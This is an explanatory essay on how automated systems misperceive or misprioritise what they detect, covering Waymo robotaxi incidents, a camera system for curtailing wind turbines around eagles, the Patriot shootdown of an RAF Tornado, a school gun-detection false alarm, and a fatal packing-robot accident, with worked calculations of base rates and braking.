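In another Phoenix case, on 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in an alley. According to the filing, the perception software had given the pole a damage score, which means it had detected the pole.

Waymo has not published how it calculates this score. In general, though, a planner compares possible paths by giving each a cost, and the damage from a likely collision is part of that cost:

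cost of continuing = probability of contact × damage score

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a car is 90% likely to hit an object if it continues, and that stopping or steering around the object carries a penalty of 5 for delay and discomfort. If the object is a cardboard box with a damage score of 2, the expected penalty for continuing is 1.8, so the car drives over it. If it is a pole with a score of 100, the expected penalty is 90, so the car avoids it. But if the software gives the pole the box's score, the car will hit the pole even if it has located the pole exactly.

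A low score was not enough on its own to cause the crash. Waymo lists four conditions, all of which had to hold:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the driveable surface.
- The perception software gave it a low damage score.
- It was in the car's intended path.
- There was nothing else near it that the car would have avoided.

The first and last conditions show what normally kept cars from hitting poles. A kerb on the map would have kept the car away whatever the score, and a bin next to the pole might have done the same, but nothing in the alley made up for the wrong score.

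The fault began in perception, which produced the damage score, and caused harm by changing the planner's priorities. Waymo updated the software to respond better to poles and added the missing hard edges to its maps. All 672 affected cars were running both updates by 6 June. Waymo has not explained whose damage the score measures. If it measures only damage to the car, a concrete post would score far higher than a cat.

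### Waymo, 2025 and 2026: stopped school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals and stay stopped until the signals are off. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars began stopping or slowing for such buses and then driving past them. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report, says Austin's school district documented 19 violations. In one, the car stopped briefly and drove on while a student was crossing the street.

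Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that the software had misjudged what the bus was waiting for. Waymo's cars already had a feature for getting out of the way of priority vehicles, such as public and school buses. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, when a car was waiting for a school bus, the software sometimes classified the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the way.

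Perception and priorities were both at fault. The software recognised the bus but wrongly predicted what it would do, then ranked getting out of the way above staying put. The older feature had caused no known trouble until engineers changed the predictions it relied on, which is a good reason to retest the whole system after changing one part.

Waymo installed corrected software in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The cars no longer prioritize clearing the way over waiting for a school bus with its signals on. This seems the right change, since the rule should protect children even when the prediction is wrong.

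Waymo also pointed out that no collision had resulted and that its cars could still detect people while passing a bus. That is somewhat reassuring, but the law makes drivers wait partly because a bus can hide a child from view, and a sensor that needs a clear line of sight can't detect a hidden child.

The violations continued after the correction. Education Week (2026) reported in January that Austin had documented 23, some after the December recall. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one in detail. On 12 January, an empty Waymo stopped for a school bus that was picking up students on the other side of an undivided road. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No",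 and the car drove past the bus.

This failure was different from the one Waymo had corrected. The software stopped the car and requested help when it was uncertain, which Cruise's software had not done. But the assistant gave the wrong answer, and that alone was enough to send the car past the extended stop arms. The NTSB's preliminary account does not include the software's estimate of whether the signals were on, so it is unclear whether the assistant overruled a correct reading or failed to correct a wrong one. Five human drivers also passed the same bus that morning.

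In November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the correction had worked. Claims Journal reports that most of the incidents the agency identified happened after Waymo said the correction was complete. The correction did not end the problem, but it may still have made incidents less frequent, since the original defect was on the road for only about two months and the period since is much longer. The later incidents may also have other causes, as the one on 12 January did. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) gives Waymo's reply that it has had no school-bus citations since March. If so, the later changes may have helped, though a citation depends on someone recording and reporting the car.

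### Waymo, 2026: closed freeway lanes

A closed lane is harder to recognise than a bus because no single object marks it. A car can label every cone correctly and still fail to detect that together they close the lane.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes two groups of incidents. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into pre-planned construction zones. Waymo says the cars did not recognise the signs, which is a perception error. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo says the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone.

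The "and/or" leaves the cause of the May incidents open. A car might have recognised the cones but moved between them to avoid a slowing or merging vehicle, or it might have treated the closed lane as ordinary empty road. To correct the first error, the planner must give more weight to the people who may be working behind the cones, whereas to correct the second, the car must detect that the lane is closed.

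Waymo restricted freeway driving after each group of incidents and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. According to the recall notice *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), Waymo began updating the software on 16 June. The update was meant to keep cars out of construction zones and to detect when a car was already inside one. Detection is a useful precaution because it gives a car that has entered a zone a chance to recover.

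Waymo's earlier update did not stop the incidents. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports at least eight more between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo released another update on 6 November to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes, but a few days later three cars entered freeway lanes that crews had closed with cones.

California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports the reasons given by the state's Department of Motor Vehicles: three cars had driven into construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions, and a fourth had tried to get past a highway patrol car holding back traffic. The department called the robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety".

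On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for places where a person directs traffic. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that they cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, and that some cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo said the closed lanes had led to no reported collisions or injuries, and that it was still developing a remedy.

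Perception and priorities are probably both at fault, and Waymo probably had not fully understood the problem when it released the earlier updates. Its good overall crash rate does not settle whether it should have kept running its cars on freeways in the meantime. Road workers stand in a closed lane because they have reason to believe no traffic will enter it. By October, Waymo knew its cars sometimes did, but the workers had no way of knowing that the cones might not stop a robotaxi.

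Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers a smaller recall, for a fault in how its cars responded to flooded lanes on faster roads. The cars could detect water that might be too deep to cross, but would sometimes slow down and keep going.

### Santa Monica, January 2026: a child the car detected

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl crossing 24th Street in Santa Monica, near an elementary school. According to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, Waymo says she stepped out from behind an SUV, and that the car detected her and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. She had minor injuries and walked to the pavement.

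On this account, perception did not fail, because the car could not have detected the girl while the SUV hid her, and it responded once she appeared. No published finding contradicts this, but the speeds and the description of what the software detected come from Waymo, and the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) is only preliminary.

It is harder to judge whether the car should have been going that fast. NHTSA (2026) noted that it was the school's normal drop-off time and that there were other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. A careful driver would take these as signs that a child might run out. The car could have slowed down for that risk without having detected the girl.

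A small difference in speed could have mattered a great deal. When a car brakes at a constant rate a over a distance d, its speed falls from u to v according to

v² = u² − 2ad

Slowing from 17 to 6 mph reduces the square of the speed by 17² − 6² = 253, so the same braking over the same distance would stop a car travelling at √253, or about 16 mph. If the car had been going about 1 mph slower, it might therefore have stopped just short of the girl. This is a rough estimate, because the published speeds are approximate and the calculation ignores the girl's own movement. But it doesn't depend on how hard the car braked, and a slower car would also have travelled less distance before the brakes took effect.

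Sources differ on the speed limit. The NTSB says the crash happened in a 25 mph area, while Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car had probably been breaking a 15 mph school limit moments before. Both could be right if the limit changed just before where she crossed.

Waymo argues that the crash shows the value of its system, because its model predicts that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. An impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph, so the car's faster reaction probably spared her a worse injury. But the comparison is with a human "in this same situation", presumably one approaching at the same speed, so it accounts for how quickly the car braked but not for its choice of speed. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, told KQED that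 many human drivers speed in school zones and that Waymos keep to the limit. This counts in Waymo's favour, but a safe speed near double-parked cars at drop-off time can be well below the limit.

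## What happens when the one at risk is an animal?

The Waymo in Santa Monica braked when a child came out from behind a parked SUV. Three months earlier, in San Francisco, another Waymo had run over a cat as it pulled away from the kerb. The cat had been beside its front wheel for almost half a minute. Waymo has published very little about what its software perceived in that case. Much better measurements exist for a camera system that stops wind turbines when it recognises an eagle.

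### KitKat

KitKat was a tabby cat who lived at Randa's Market, a shop on 16th Street in San Francisco, and was well known in the neighbourhood. At about 11:40 p.m. on 27 October 2025, a Waymo driverless car stopped outside to pick up passengers and ran him over as it left. Mission Local (2025), a local news site, reported the company's statement that a cat had "darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away". Two witnesses told the site that he had first sat in front of the car for about seven seconds.

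Security footage that the shop's owner released in December supported the witnesses' accounts. According to Mission Local, it shows KitKat under the car, near the front right tyre, for about 25 seconds. A passer-by, Meg Brigman, crouched and tried to coax him out, but he moved further underneath. She backed away, and within seconds the car drove off and a rear tyre ran over him.

Waymo's report to NHTSA describes the cat sitting "partially under the front right corner" of the car while passengers boarded. In KQED's *Death, Robotaxis, and a Cat Named KitKat*, Mission Local's managing editor says the company's account and the witnesses' could both be true. That is fair if "darted" in Waymo's statement refers to KitKat's last retreat, but the statement left out the 25 seconds in which the car might have registered him and waited.

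It is still unclear how the software classified and tracked KitKat. The report to NHTSA does not settle this, because Waymo's staff could have worked out the cat's position from recorded video afterwards. Missy Cummings, who heads a robotics centre at George Mason University, told Mission Local that the car had almost certainly detected KitKat while he was in front of it. If so, the software may have classified him as something it could ignore, tracked him as an animal but dropped the track once he was out of view, or kept the track and predicted that he would move away. Each of these errors would need a different correction.

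Waymo confirmed to the New York Times that its cars have no sensors underneath. Experts told Mission Local that sensors there would soon be too dirty to work. Cummings thinks the deeper problem is that the cars lack "object permanence", the understanding that something out of sight is still there. She also said that autonomous vehicles "don't have a memory", but that is too strong as a general claim, because driving software stores tracking histories, as Cruise's did for the woman its car hit.

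Her main point still holds, because a car could use memory to make up for a missing sensor. The software could record that something had gone under the car, then wait until the sensors around the car detected it coming out, or ask remote staff for help. This would sometimes delay a ride for a cat that had slipped away unnoticed. But the Cruise crash had shown two years earlier what can happen when a car moves off with someone underneath, and Cummings called KitKat's death "100 percent foreseeable". A small child could crawl into the same place, so the case for such a rule does not depend on how much a cat's life counts.

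The car also had a clue in Brigman's behaviour. In The New York Times' *How Kit Kat Was Killed* (2025), Waymo's spokeswoman said that the car pulled away once the pedestrian had moved out of its path. This suggests that the software treated her as an obstacle rather than as a sign that something was wrong. Matthew Wansley, a law professor who studies automotive technology, told the paper that inferring a problem from a person's behaviour sounds hard for a driving system. Brigman believes a human driver would have stopped and asked if everything was all right. Many probably would have, but some would not have noticed her, and human drivers kill hundreds of animals in San Francisco every year.

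### Dogs in the road

On the evening of 30 November 2025, a Waymo car hit a small, unleashed dog in San Francisco's Western Addition. In its report to NHTSA, Waymo said the car was traveling at 20 mph and the dog was in its lane, but did not mention braking or whether the software had detected the dog.

A passenger quoted in KTVU's *Waymo hits a dog in San Francisco* estimated that the dog weighed 20 to 30 pounds. The car kept going after the impact, and the passenger could not work out how to stop it while his family screamed. He was sure a human driver would have reacted to the bump, even if that driver might also have hit the dog. Waymo later told the New York Times that the dog had died.

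Waymo told NHTSA that in August 2024 one of its cars braked heavily for a small dog that ran out between parked cars, and hit it while coming to a stop. It also reported that in June 2026 another car slowed and steered left for a dog that then ran into its front right side. The cars evidently detected both dogs but had too little time or space to avoid them. Correctly classifying an animal may not prevent a collision either. In *A Waymo driverless car hit and killed a 'small dog'*, Guzman (2023) reports that, according to Waymo, its system had correctly identified the dog but could not avoid it.

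A collision in October 2024 is more troubling because the animal did not run out in front of the car. According to Waymo's report to NHTSA, a car travelling at 31 mph hit a small dog that was lying in the road, apparently after an earlier vehicle had struck it. The software might have missed the dog or labelled it as debris that was safe to drive over, but the report does not include the label.

The No Kill Advocacy Center's *Waymo hits a dog* counted at least 14 animal collisions and five deaths from mid-2021 to late 2025. These figures cannot be used to measure how often the cars misread animals, because they leave out every animal the cars avoided and do not separate perception errors from collisions that no driver could have prevented.

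### Tesla, Waymo and animals at night

In early October 2026, Tesla moved the closing time of its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, from 10 p.m. to 11 p.m. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, said the main remaining problem was avoiding pets that are hard to see at night, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac". Lambert (2026) notes in *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night* that the service ran until midnight when it opened in June 2025.

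Tesla's cars rely on cameras, which need light and contrast to separate an animal from the road. Lidar supplies its own light, so it works much the same in the dark. Waymo's newest cars carry four lidars and six radars as well as 13 cameras, according to *Musk says Tesla's robotaxis still cannot reliably see pets at night* (Popa, 2026). Musk has long opposed lidar, arguing in part that conflicting sensors make a car less safe.

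Later that month, Musk called Waymo's cars "pet destroyers" in a livestreamed interview and said that Tesla had solved the problem and would release an update. Ghanamma's *Elon Musk calls Waymo robotaxis ‘pet destroyers’* (2026), a repost of a Daily Mail article, notes that he gave no timeline or data. It adds that Waymo reported at least nine crashes involving animals between July 2025 and July 2026. Tesla reported one, involving a robotaxi with a human supervisor.

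The comparison is almost no evidence of which system detects animals better. Popa puts Waymo's driverless fleet at roughly 4,000 cars, running around the clock, and Tesla's in Austin at about 17. Nine collisions a year among 4,000 cars is about one per 440 cars. At that rate, a fleet of 17 would have one roughly every 26 years, so it would be expected to go a year without one.

Lambert and Popa are right that lidar addresses the weakness Musk described, but Waymo's cars have lidar and still hit animals. Lidar could not have detected KitKat once he was under the car, or given the cars more room to stop for dogs that ran out. Tesla's shorter hours are a reasonable precaution against a known weakness, though a service that runs until 11 p.m. still operates for hours in the dark.

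### A camera system that looks for eagles

Eagles sometimes fly into wind turbine blades, and operators can face prosecution when a protected bird dies. One way to prevent these collisions is curtailment, which means stopping a turbine when an eagle comes near. The IdentiFlight system does this automatically. Cameras on towers detect and track flying objects up to a kilometre away, and software classifies each one as an eagle or not.

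Duerr, Parsons and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of an artificial intelligence-based system to curtail wind turbines*, tested it for a year from June 2018 at the Manzana wind farm in California. The system ordered a stop when its confidence that a target was an eagle exceeded 89% and one of two further conditions held:

- The target was inside an inner cylinder of air around the turbine.
- It was inside a larger cylinder and on course to reach the blades within 60 seconds.

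The order ended three minutes after the conditions no longer held. These stops were virtual: the computer recorded each order, but no turbine slowed.

The system saved a record of each target about once a second, usually with an image. Two raptor biologists who did not know the system's labels separately judged whether each tracked target was an eagle, and a third settled disagreements. They agreed with the system on 77% of the eagle records and 85% of the others.

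These are percentages of records, and a single eagle circling for five minutes can produce hundreds of them. The system may recognise the eagle in some records and not in others. When the biologists could not definitely identify something, they counted it as a non-eagle, so a few of the apparent false alarms may have been real eagles in poor images. The figures exclude any eagle that the cameras never detected.

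The wind company Avangrid Renewables funded the study, took part in most of it, and employed two of its authors. The company benefits from avoiding both needless turbine stops and eagle deaths. But it did not make the system, and the results are hardly favorable.

### Why most of the stops were for other birds

The system issued 850 stop orders for eagles and 5,439 for other targets, mostly common ravens. It classified about 85% of the non-eagle records correctly, yet more than six in seven of its stop orders were for the wrong target, mainly because eagles were rare. Only 7.3% of the records that the biologists could judge showed one.

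The share of "eagle" labels that are correct depends on three quantities:

share correct = r × h / (r × h + (1 − r) × f)

At Manzana, 7.3% of records showed an eagle. The system recognised 77% of those and wrongly labelled 14.8% of the other records as eagles. These rates imply that only about 29% of its "eagle" labels were right. With the same error rates and equal numbers of eagle and non-eagle records, 84% would have been right.

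In the study's first period, the system missed 9% of eagle records and mislabeled 15% of the other records as eagles. In the last period, these error rates were nearly the same, at 10% and 16%. But the share of records showing an eagle had fallen from 6.5% to 2.1%, so the share of "eagle" labels that were correct fell from 30% to 11%.

The 89% threshold did not prevent this. With well-calibrated confidence scores, at least 89% of the targets above the threshold should have been eagles, but only 14% of the stop orders were for eagles. Part of the gap may come from a difference between the mix of birds at the site and the mix in the images used to develop the software. If a score of 0.89 is accurate where half the targets are eagles, it means odds of about 8 to 1 in favour of an eagle. At Manzana, non-eagle records outnumbered eagle records by nearly 13 to 1, so the same evidence would give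 odds of about 0.6 to 1, or a probability of 39%. Ravens may also have come closer to the turbines. About 31% of the stops for non-eagles involved a target that came within 100 metres of the area swept by the blades, compared with 10% of the stops for eagles.

These false alarms were numerous, but they would have stopped the turbines for little time overall. The average order lasted under four minutes, and the stops for non-eagles added up to 301 hours. The cameras fully or partly covered 21 turbines, which together have about 184,000 hours in a year, so the needless stops would have taken up less than 0.2% of that time. The share of generating time lost would be somewhat higher, because turbines stand idle in light winds. Repeated stopping also causes wear.

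A stop for a raven counts as a false alarm only because the operator set out to protect eagles. The target entered the area swept by the blades in 298 of the non-eagle stops and 13 of the eagle stops. If the turbines had really stopped, some of those false alarms might have saved a bird's life.

### A more accurate system that missed more eagles

The system changed several times during the year. The percentages below come from the study's counts.

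| System in use | All records correct | Eagle records missed | False alarms among other records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, using size, colour and similar features | 85.4% | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| First neural network | 93.8% | 31.4% | 4.3% |
| Same network, with faulty lens seals | 88.9% | 34.7% | 8.7% |
| New seals, with features able to override the network | 77.7% | 16.0% | 23.0% |
| Upgraded network, without the override | 84.3% | 10.1% | 15.9% |

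The first update raised overall accuracy by more than eight percentage points but more than tripled the share of eagle records that the system missed. Overall accuracy rose despite the extra misses because eagles made up only about 7% of the records. The share of eagles missed rose by 22 points, which lowered overall accuracy by about 1.6 points, while the false alarm rate on everything else fell by nearly 11 points, which raised overall accuracy by about 10.

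The engineers had designed this network to stop mistaking ravens for eagles, and it did. The next major change, the override, made the opposite trade-off, roughly halving the misses but giving the lowest overall accuracy of the year. After all the changes, the system performed about as well as the simpler original.

The comparison is imperfect because each version ran in a different season with a different mix of birds, but the fall in one error and the rise in the other match what the engineers intended. Duerr and colleagues conclude that operators could adjust the balance to their tolerance for risk. Choosing a setting means deciding how many needless stops are worth accepting to avoid missing one eagle.

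### How many eagles did it save in Wyoming?

The California study could not measure IdentiFlight's effect on deaths because no turbine slowed there. In *Eagle fatalities are reduced by automated curtailment of wind turbines*, McClure, Roleck and colleagues (2021) had already tried to measure it at the Top of the World wind farm in Wyoming, where the system did stop turbines. They compared deaths there before and after the system started running with deaths at a wind farm 15 km away without it.

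Estimated deaths fell by 63% at the first site and rose by 113% at the comparison site. The first site's death rate was therefore about 17% (0.37 / 2.13) of what it would have been if it had followed the comparison site's trend. The headline result, an 82% reduction with a 95% interval from 75% to 89%, comes from this calculation and depends heavily on the rise at the comparison site.

Huso and Dalthorp (2023), in *Reanalysis indicates little evidence of reduction in eagle mortality rate*, object that the first paper compared a four-year average with a single year afterwards, and so ignored how much deaths vary from year to year. They argue that one site in one year cannot show what caused the change. The calculation also assumed that the site would otherwise have followed exactly the same trend as its neighbour, and the analysis left out seven of 42 reported deaths without a clear reason.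 Their corrected estimate is a 50% reduction, with an interval from an 89% reduction to a 159% increase.

The original team had meanwhile responded to earlier feedback with more data and new methods. *Confirmation that eagle fatalities can be reduced by automated curtailment* (2022) reports a slightly larger reduction, 85%, but the interval now runs from 12% to 100%. Annual eagle deaths fell by about 4.9 more than at the comparison site, though the interval just includes zero. The team estimates a 0.97 probability that deaths declined relative to the comparison site.

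The critics are right that the first result was far too precise, and the original team's own wider interval supports them. The system still more likely than not saved eagles, because both sides' central estimates are large reductions and stopping a turbine obviously makes it less dangerous. But the 0.97 probability is only that deaths declined, not that the cameras caused the decline, and a single site with few deaths a year cannot establish how large the benefit was.

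A similar benefit might not follow in California. Duerr and colleagues note that turbines at the North American site with the reported 82–85% reductions could stop in as little as 20 seconds, while those at Manzana took about 60 on average. Under the Manzana rule, the system ordered a stop for birds outside the inner cylinder only when it predicted a collision within 60 seconds. An eagle could therefore have reached the blades while they were still turning, even if the system had labelled it correctly.

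## What happens when weapons, security systems and factory robots mistake what they see?

When the camera system at a wind farm mistakes a raven for an eagle, a turbine stops for a few minutes. A false alarm in an air-defence system can lead to a missile launch, and one in a school can bring armed police. Designers of such systems therefore often have a person check the machine's classification before anyone responds to it. During the Iraq war, a US missile crew failed to catch a classification error and killed two British airmen. At a school near Baltimore, staff recognised a false alarm within two minutes, but police still handcuffed a boy.

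### Patriot, March 2003: a Tornado labelled as a missile

Patriot is a US Army system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and can shoot them down. Its main job in the 2003 Iraq war was to stop ballistic missiles, but its crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a crew fired at what its system had labelled an anti-radiation missile. The target was a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The pilot and navigator died instantly.

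The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry. The Patriot software identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to an identification signal. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

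The identification signal is part of Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), a system in which a ground station sends a query and a friendly aircraft replies automatically. Mode 4, the encrypted version, had worked when the Tornado's ground crew checked it before the engines started. But the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft replied to any query during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that might not have shown in the cockpit. If the aircraft had sent a Mode 4 reply, it would not have been mislabelled and the missile would not have been launched.

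The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

| Possible check | What happened |
|---|---|
| Query Mode 4 | The battery's equipment worked, but the Tornado did not reply |
| Query Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used | The battery had not loaded the codes |
| Consult a wider picture of the airspace | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the US, which left only a radio relay through a nearby battery |
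| Wait for the flight path to change | The crew fired first, as its training encouraged |

Waiting would probably have saved the airmen, because the board expected the system to have reclassified the Tornado once it changed course. But if the label had been right, a missile would have been heading straight at the system's crew, and waiting could have killed them. It is less clear that Mode 1 codes would have prevented the deaths. The board counted the absence of the codes as a contributory factor, but they would have helped only if the fault had left that mode working.

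The one check that the crew did complete added very little. The missing reply was already among the software's reasons for the label, so it could hardly serve as independent confirmation. This matters for any system in which a person approves a machine's label:

chance of a wrong response = chance of a wrong label × chance that the person approves it, given that it is wrong

Operators may approve nearly every wrong label if they have only the software's symbol and the same missing reply from the aircraft that the software used. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software mislabels one friendly aircraft in 10,000. If operators approved one in 100 of those wrong labels, the combined error rate would be one in a million, but if they approved nearly all of them, it would stay close to one in 10,000.

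Training made this worse. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they practised against generic threats rather than learning to recognise false alarms. FlightGlobal reports that a separate investigation by US Central Command described the operators as newly trained, while the British board called them fully trained, and both can be true. FlightGlobal also attributes the wrong label to the missing communications equipment, but on the British account the flight profile and the lack of an IFF response were enough to produce it. The equipment would have given the crew a chance to correct the label.

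When the British board writes that the battery was operating "autonomously", it means that the battery was working apart from its headquarters. The software assigned the label, and the crew launched the missile in compliance with its rules of engagement. Other people had written those rules, set the criteria, and planned a return route that did not account for the Patriot batteries' positions. A ministerial statement in Hansard (2004), the record of the British Parliament, names the misidentification as the immediate cause but adds that no single cause was to blame.

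The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the whole war. In the public summary of its classified report, the board judged the missile defence a substantial success. Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success. They also fired on coalition aircraft in two incidents, killing three airmen. In a third incident, the crew of a US aircraft attacked a Patriot battery that they believed was the enemy's.

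The committee blamed the poor performance of Mode 4, which many training exercises had already exposed, and the failure of air-defence systems to share tracking data. It also criticised a "largely automatic" operating protocol. Such a protocol suits a heavy missile attack, but this war involved some 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of enemy missiles, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each real target. Two incidents is a very low error rate for 41,000 flights but an alarmingly high one relative to nine real targets, because friendly flights so outnumbered enemy missiles. A fairly accurate eagle detector mostly stopped turbines for ravens for the same reason.

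The committee's main remedy for the protocol was more operator involvement and control. This would not have been enough in the Tornado's case, because the operators already controlled the launch but lacked the information to use that control well. The committee's other recommendations, to fix Mode 4 and connect the systems better, address that problem more directly. A British recommendation that every aircraft complete an IFF check with a controlling authority after take-off does so too. That check would probably have exposed the Tornado's fault hours or minutes before anyone had to decide whether to fire.

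### Baltimore County, October 2025: an alert that staff had cancelled

On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was sitting with his football teammates outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. At 7:04 p.m., Omnilert, software that searches images from the school's cameras for guns, issued an alert about him.

Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) sets out what should happen next. Trained safety staff review each alert. They notify the police if they validate it, and no one takes further action if they cancel it. Three people reviewed this one, including a school safety official from the county police, and cancelled it by 7:06. Eleven minutes later, the school's principal reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school. Because it was after hours, that officer called the local precinct. The first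 police arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon".

Allen had been holding a bag of Doritos. In WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, he said that about eight police cars then pulled up and officers pointed guns at him, ordered him to his knees and handcuffed him. "The first thing I was wondering was, was I about to die?" he said in an interview that CNN quoted.

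In an investigative report quoted by The Baltimore Banner, Maryland's Inspector General for Education explains how the principal missed the cancellation. The alert came as a text message with a link to a video. The principal opened the link, paused the video and zoomed in on the image. Anyone doing this on a phone could overlook a second text saying that staff had cancelled the alert. The principal noticed that text only after the police had searched the grounds.

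The principal's mistake is understandable, and the design made it likely. Fifteen people received the original alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department, and most had no part in reviewing it. The school system says it sends those people alerts and cancellations for awareness only. In practice, it sent people who could summon armed police an unverified claim that a pupil had a gun, then relied on a separate message to stop them.

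Software had flagged a possible gun and three reviewers had rejected the alert, but the police set out with a report of a person with a weapon and no mention of the doubt. Similarly, a car's forecasting software may receive only a classifier's top label, without its uncertainty. The police department defended its officers, who had responded to the report they were given. WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* reports that the officers questioned the alert themselves.

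Accounts differ on what the software mistook for a gun. The inspector general found that it had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which held an unidentified item near his hip, and had not flagged the bag itself. A company spokesperson said that lighting and other image problems had made the bag look like a gun. These explanations are hard to reconcile fully, but the alert was false on either one. The inspector general also found no evidence of racial bias, noting that the software does not consider race. Allen's grandfather was unconvinced, and asked whether the principal would have called the police about white pupils. An algorithm that ignores race can still make more mistakes about some groups than others, so the software's design alone can't rule out bias.

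False alarms were routine. According to the inspector general, the system had sent staff thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% needed a police response. It can still be useful, because a school may accept many false alarms to avoid missing one gun. But if so few alerts need the police, identifying real threats depends mostly on human review, and nobody should be able to skip that review by accident. ArcaMax reports that Omnilert has also made the opposite error, failing to detect the weapon used in a January 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville.

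The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, showing the alerts to all of them in the same app, and training staff and police twice a year. The office could not verify that staff had received training before the system went live, because the schools provided no attendance records. The school system accepted the recommendations and had retrained its administrators by the end of November.

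More training may help, but it would be better to send alerts only to the reviewers until they have made a decision. If there were a gun, this would delay the warning to the principal, by a minute or two if reviewers always worked as fast as they did at Kenwood, which is a serious drawback during a shooting. The schools could reduce this problem by sending alerts to everyone immediately but requiring any call to the police to go through the reviewers, unless somebody has seen a weapon themselves.

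### Goseong, November 2023: a robot built to detect boxes

On 7 November 2023, an industrial robot killed a man in his forties at a vegetable packing plant in Goseong, South Korea. He worked for a company that installs such robots and was checking the sensor on this one, which lifted boxes of peppers onto pallets. The robot's arms seized him and pressed him against a conveyor belt, and he died of head and chest injuries.

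The first reports of the worker's death described a classification error. *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot* (The Korea Times, 2023) reported that the machine had "apparently failed to differentiate him from the boxes", and The Asia Business Daily ran the headline *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident*.

Police gave a different account within two days. Kim's Associated Press report, *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death*, quotes the head of investigations at the Goseong police station, who said the robot was not an advanced AI machine and simply moved boxes onto pallets. A second police official, who spoke anonymously, said, "It's clearly not a case where a robot confused a human with a ..." The official said security video showed the man approaching the robot with a box in his hands, which had probably triggered it.

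If that is right, the robot may have detected a box correctly. The error was that it would have responded the same way whether or not a person was holding the box. A better box classifier would not have saved him. The machine needed a way to detect people, or a safeguard that required no recognition, such as a gate that cuts the power when somebody enters.

Police initially suspected human error more than a fault in the machine, but they were still examining whether it was defective or badly designed, and no final official finding seems to have become public. Any human error may have been the man's, if he broke a safety rule, or his employer's or the plant's, if they let him test a live machine without protection. On the available evidence, the decisions that mattered were about how people could work near the machine, which did not itself make a decision about a person.

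An earlier US case also shows why a sensor is a poor substitute for keeping people clear of the machine. eLCOSH's *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018) reports that the raised forks of a driverless forklift came down on a worker at a water bottling plant in December 2015. Strips of torn pallet wrapping often blocked the sensors on the plant's vehicles.

### The legal presumption that a person is a civilian

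None of these three systems had to decide whether a person was a lawful target. An autonomous weapon directed at people would, and the law of war has a rule for doubtful cases in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) explains that Article 48 requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants at all times and to direct operations only against military objectives. Under Article 50(1), a person counts as a civilian if there is doubt. Article 52(3) has a similar rule for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as homes and schools. The rule for doubtful cases concerns attacks in war, and is much narrower than a general presumption that an unknown object is a person.

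Brehm (2019) points out in *Targeting people* that attackers must do "everything feasible" to verify that a target is not protected, and must suspend or cancel an attack that would cause disproportionate civilian harm. An attacker must therefore first try to reduce any doubt, and the presumption applies to any that remains.

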